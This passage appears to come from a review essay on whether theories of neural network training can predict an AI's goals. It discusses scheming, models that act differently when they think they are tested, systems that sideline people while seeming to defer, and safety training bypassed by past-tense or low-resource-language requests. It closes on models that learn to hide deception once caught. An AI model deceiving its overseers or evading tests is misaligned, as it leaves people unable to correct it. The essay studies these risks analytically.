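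Belrose and Pope's own use of spectral bias shows how weak that step can be. They argue that a preference for slowly varying functions counts against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. But ordinary assistants also routinely change their behaviour abruptly in response to small differences in input. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" differ by one word and need very different answers.

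Frequency also depends on the variable it is measured against. A model might have an internal estimate of the probability that someone is testing it, and its behaviour could change gradually with that estimate but abruptly with the wording of the prompt. Hubinger's simplicity argument has a similar gap, because the biases were measured on small functions, images and short texts, and he applies them to goals.

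In a LessWrong review of research on inductive bias, Quintin Pope wrote that the real bottleneck in using the neural tangent kernel for alignment is the difficulty of expressing deception and power-seeking in terms of the kernel. He suggested studying the kernels of pretrained language models, because pretraining has probably made meaningful behaviours easier to learn and so easier to find in the kernel. In a toy task of classifying points as inside or outside a disc, the kernel's biases came to match the disc during training. Pope knew of no attempt to measure these biases in a trained language model.

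To use this idea as a forecast, a researcher would have to define deception as behaviour on particular inputs, including some where deceptive and honest models act differently. Before training, they would calculate how easily the network learns each behaviour, then compare the resulting ranking with what new runs learn. If the ranking reliably predicted which runs produce deceptive models, it would answer the objection that low-level biases are the wrong kind of fact for predicting goals.

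### Simple versions of human values

A bias toward simplicity could also cause harm without scheming. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine developers who specify the intended behaviour with a constitution and thousands of pages of rules. With limited data, training might favour simpler behaviour that ignores some of the exceptions in those rules.

Their formula from singular learning theory can be used to estimate roughly how much data it takes to favor a solution that follows an exception. Suppose the exception matters in one example out of 10,000, and ignoring it raises the loss on that example by 1, so the average loss rises by only 0.0001. If following the exception adds 5 to the complexity measure λ, the more accurate solution becomes more probable only after about 670,000 examples, of which about 67 involve the exception. If the exception matters in one example out of 100, about 4,170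 examples are enough, and about 42 of them involve it. Developers can therefore offset some of the bias by including more examples of rare but important cases, but only if they know which cases to include.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry about patterns that are common in the data. One is that acquiring resources helps with almost any goal. Another is that people often make poor decisions, and a very capable system might learn from this to sideline them while seeming to defer. Compressing a model to run on phones or robots could also remove the exceptions it learned in training, because compression trades accuracy for simplicity.

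This argument has firmer mathematics behind it than the argument about scheming, but that mathematics applies to Bayesian learning, not SGD. The argument also assumes that human values are complex, which depends on the description language. If a pretrained model already has the necessary concepts, acting on them might add very little to λ. The argument would look much weaker if models usually learned rare moral exceptions as early as the general rule, or if the solutions that followed the exceptions did not have a higher λ.

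### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", but they accept that goals belong to another level of description. They want the theory to make quantitative predictions about averages over many weights and examples. They compare it to physics, where Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas without describing individual molecules. Scaling laws and the edge of stability are early examples of such regularities.

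They also compare the study of trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. In their view, learning mechanics is the furthest of the three from goals. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, lies in between. They hope a theory of training can make the basic concepts of interpretability precise and explain how training produces the mechanisms that interpretability researchers find.

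They list ten open problems that they expect such a theory to solve within a decade. One is whether deep learning minimises any measure of complexity and, if so, which one. Hubinger's argument requires an answer to that question as a premise, so even the optimists cannot yet complete it.

Skeptics grant that some theory of this kind will exist but doubt that it will cover much or be very useful in practice. Its clearest practical success is hyperparameter transfer, and most of the transfer rules follow from a short argument about how sums grow with width. Much of the remaining work explains effects that experimenters had already found. The theory is also not meant to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, which someone auditing a model for a hidden goal would need to know. Another criticism is that the missing piece is a theory of data. Simon and colleagues reply that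 both theories are necessary.

Averages can also hide differences between training runs. If one seed in ten produced a model with a dangerous goal, a law could predict the average loss exactly without revealing that.

Predicting a scaling law's exponent from the data and architecture, before anyone trains a model, would be strong evidence for the optimists. If nobody can do this after another decade of work, that would count against them. The skeptics would have to reconsider if the theory predicted an unknown effect in a frontier model and the effect turned out to be useful.

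### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by what researchers can do with their understanding of training. They describe three abilities, in order of difficulty:

1. **Predict.** Forecast a property of the model from its training setup.
2. **Intervene.** Recognise that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirect it while training is still under way.
3. **Design.** Choose the desired properties in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces them.

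They regard these abilities as signs of understanding, not as the aim, because a laboratory could find a recipe that works by trying thousands, without knowing why it works.

Researchers cannot yet design even properties much simpler than goals. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. Matching those percentages in the training data is not enough, and they know of no training method that works.

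For goals, the only evidence at the first level is some success at predicting the effects of fine-tuning. The CoinRun experiment comes closest to design, since moving the coin in a few training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the researchers knew exactly which two goals they had to separate.

Developers can change a model's behaviour without a theory, by testing the finished model and training it further. Biderman and colleagues object that such fixes are brittle. Safety training can fail when a user puts a harmful request in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and further fine-tuning on harmless data can undo it. Their case for studying the whole of training would be weaker if such fixes worked reliably on new inputs, in larger models and after further fine-tuning.

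Developers also have to notice a problem before they can intervene. They will probably find and correct many obvious failures, so the model they release may not be the one training would produce by default. Deception is harder to correct. If developers catch a model deceiving them and train it to stop, it may become more honest or only more careful about when it deceives, and in either case it would pass the test that caught it. Hubinger expects it to become more careful, because that is the smaller change to the network.
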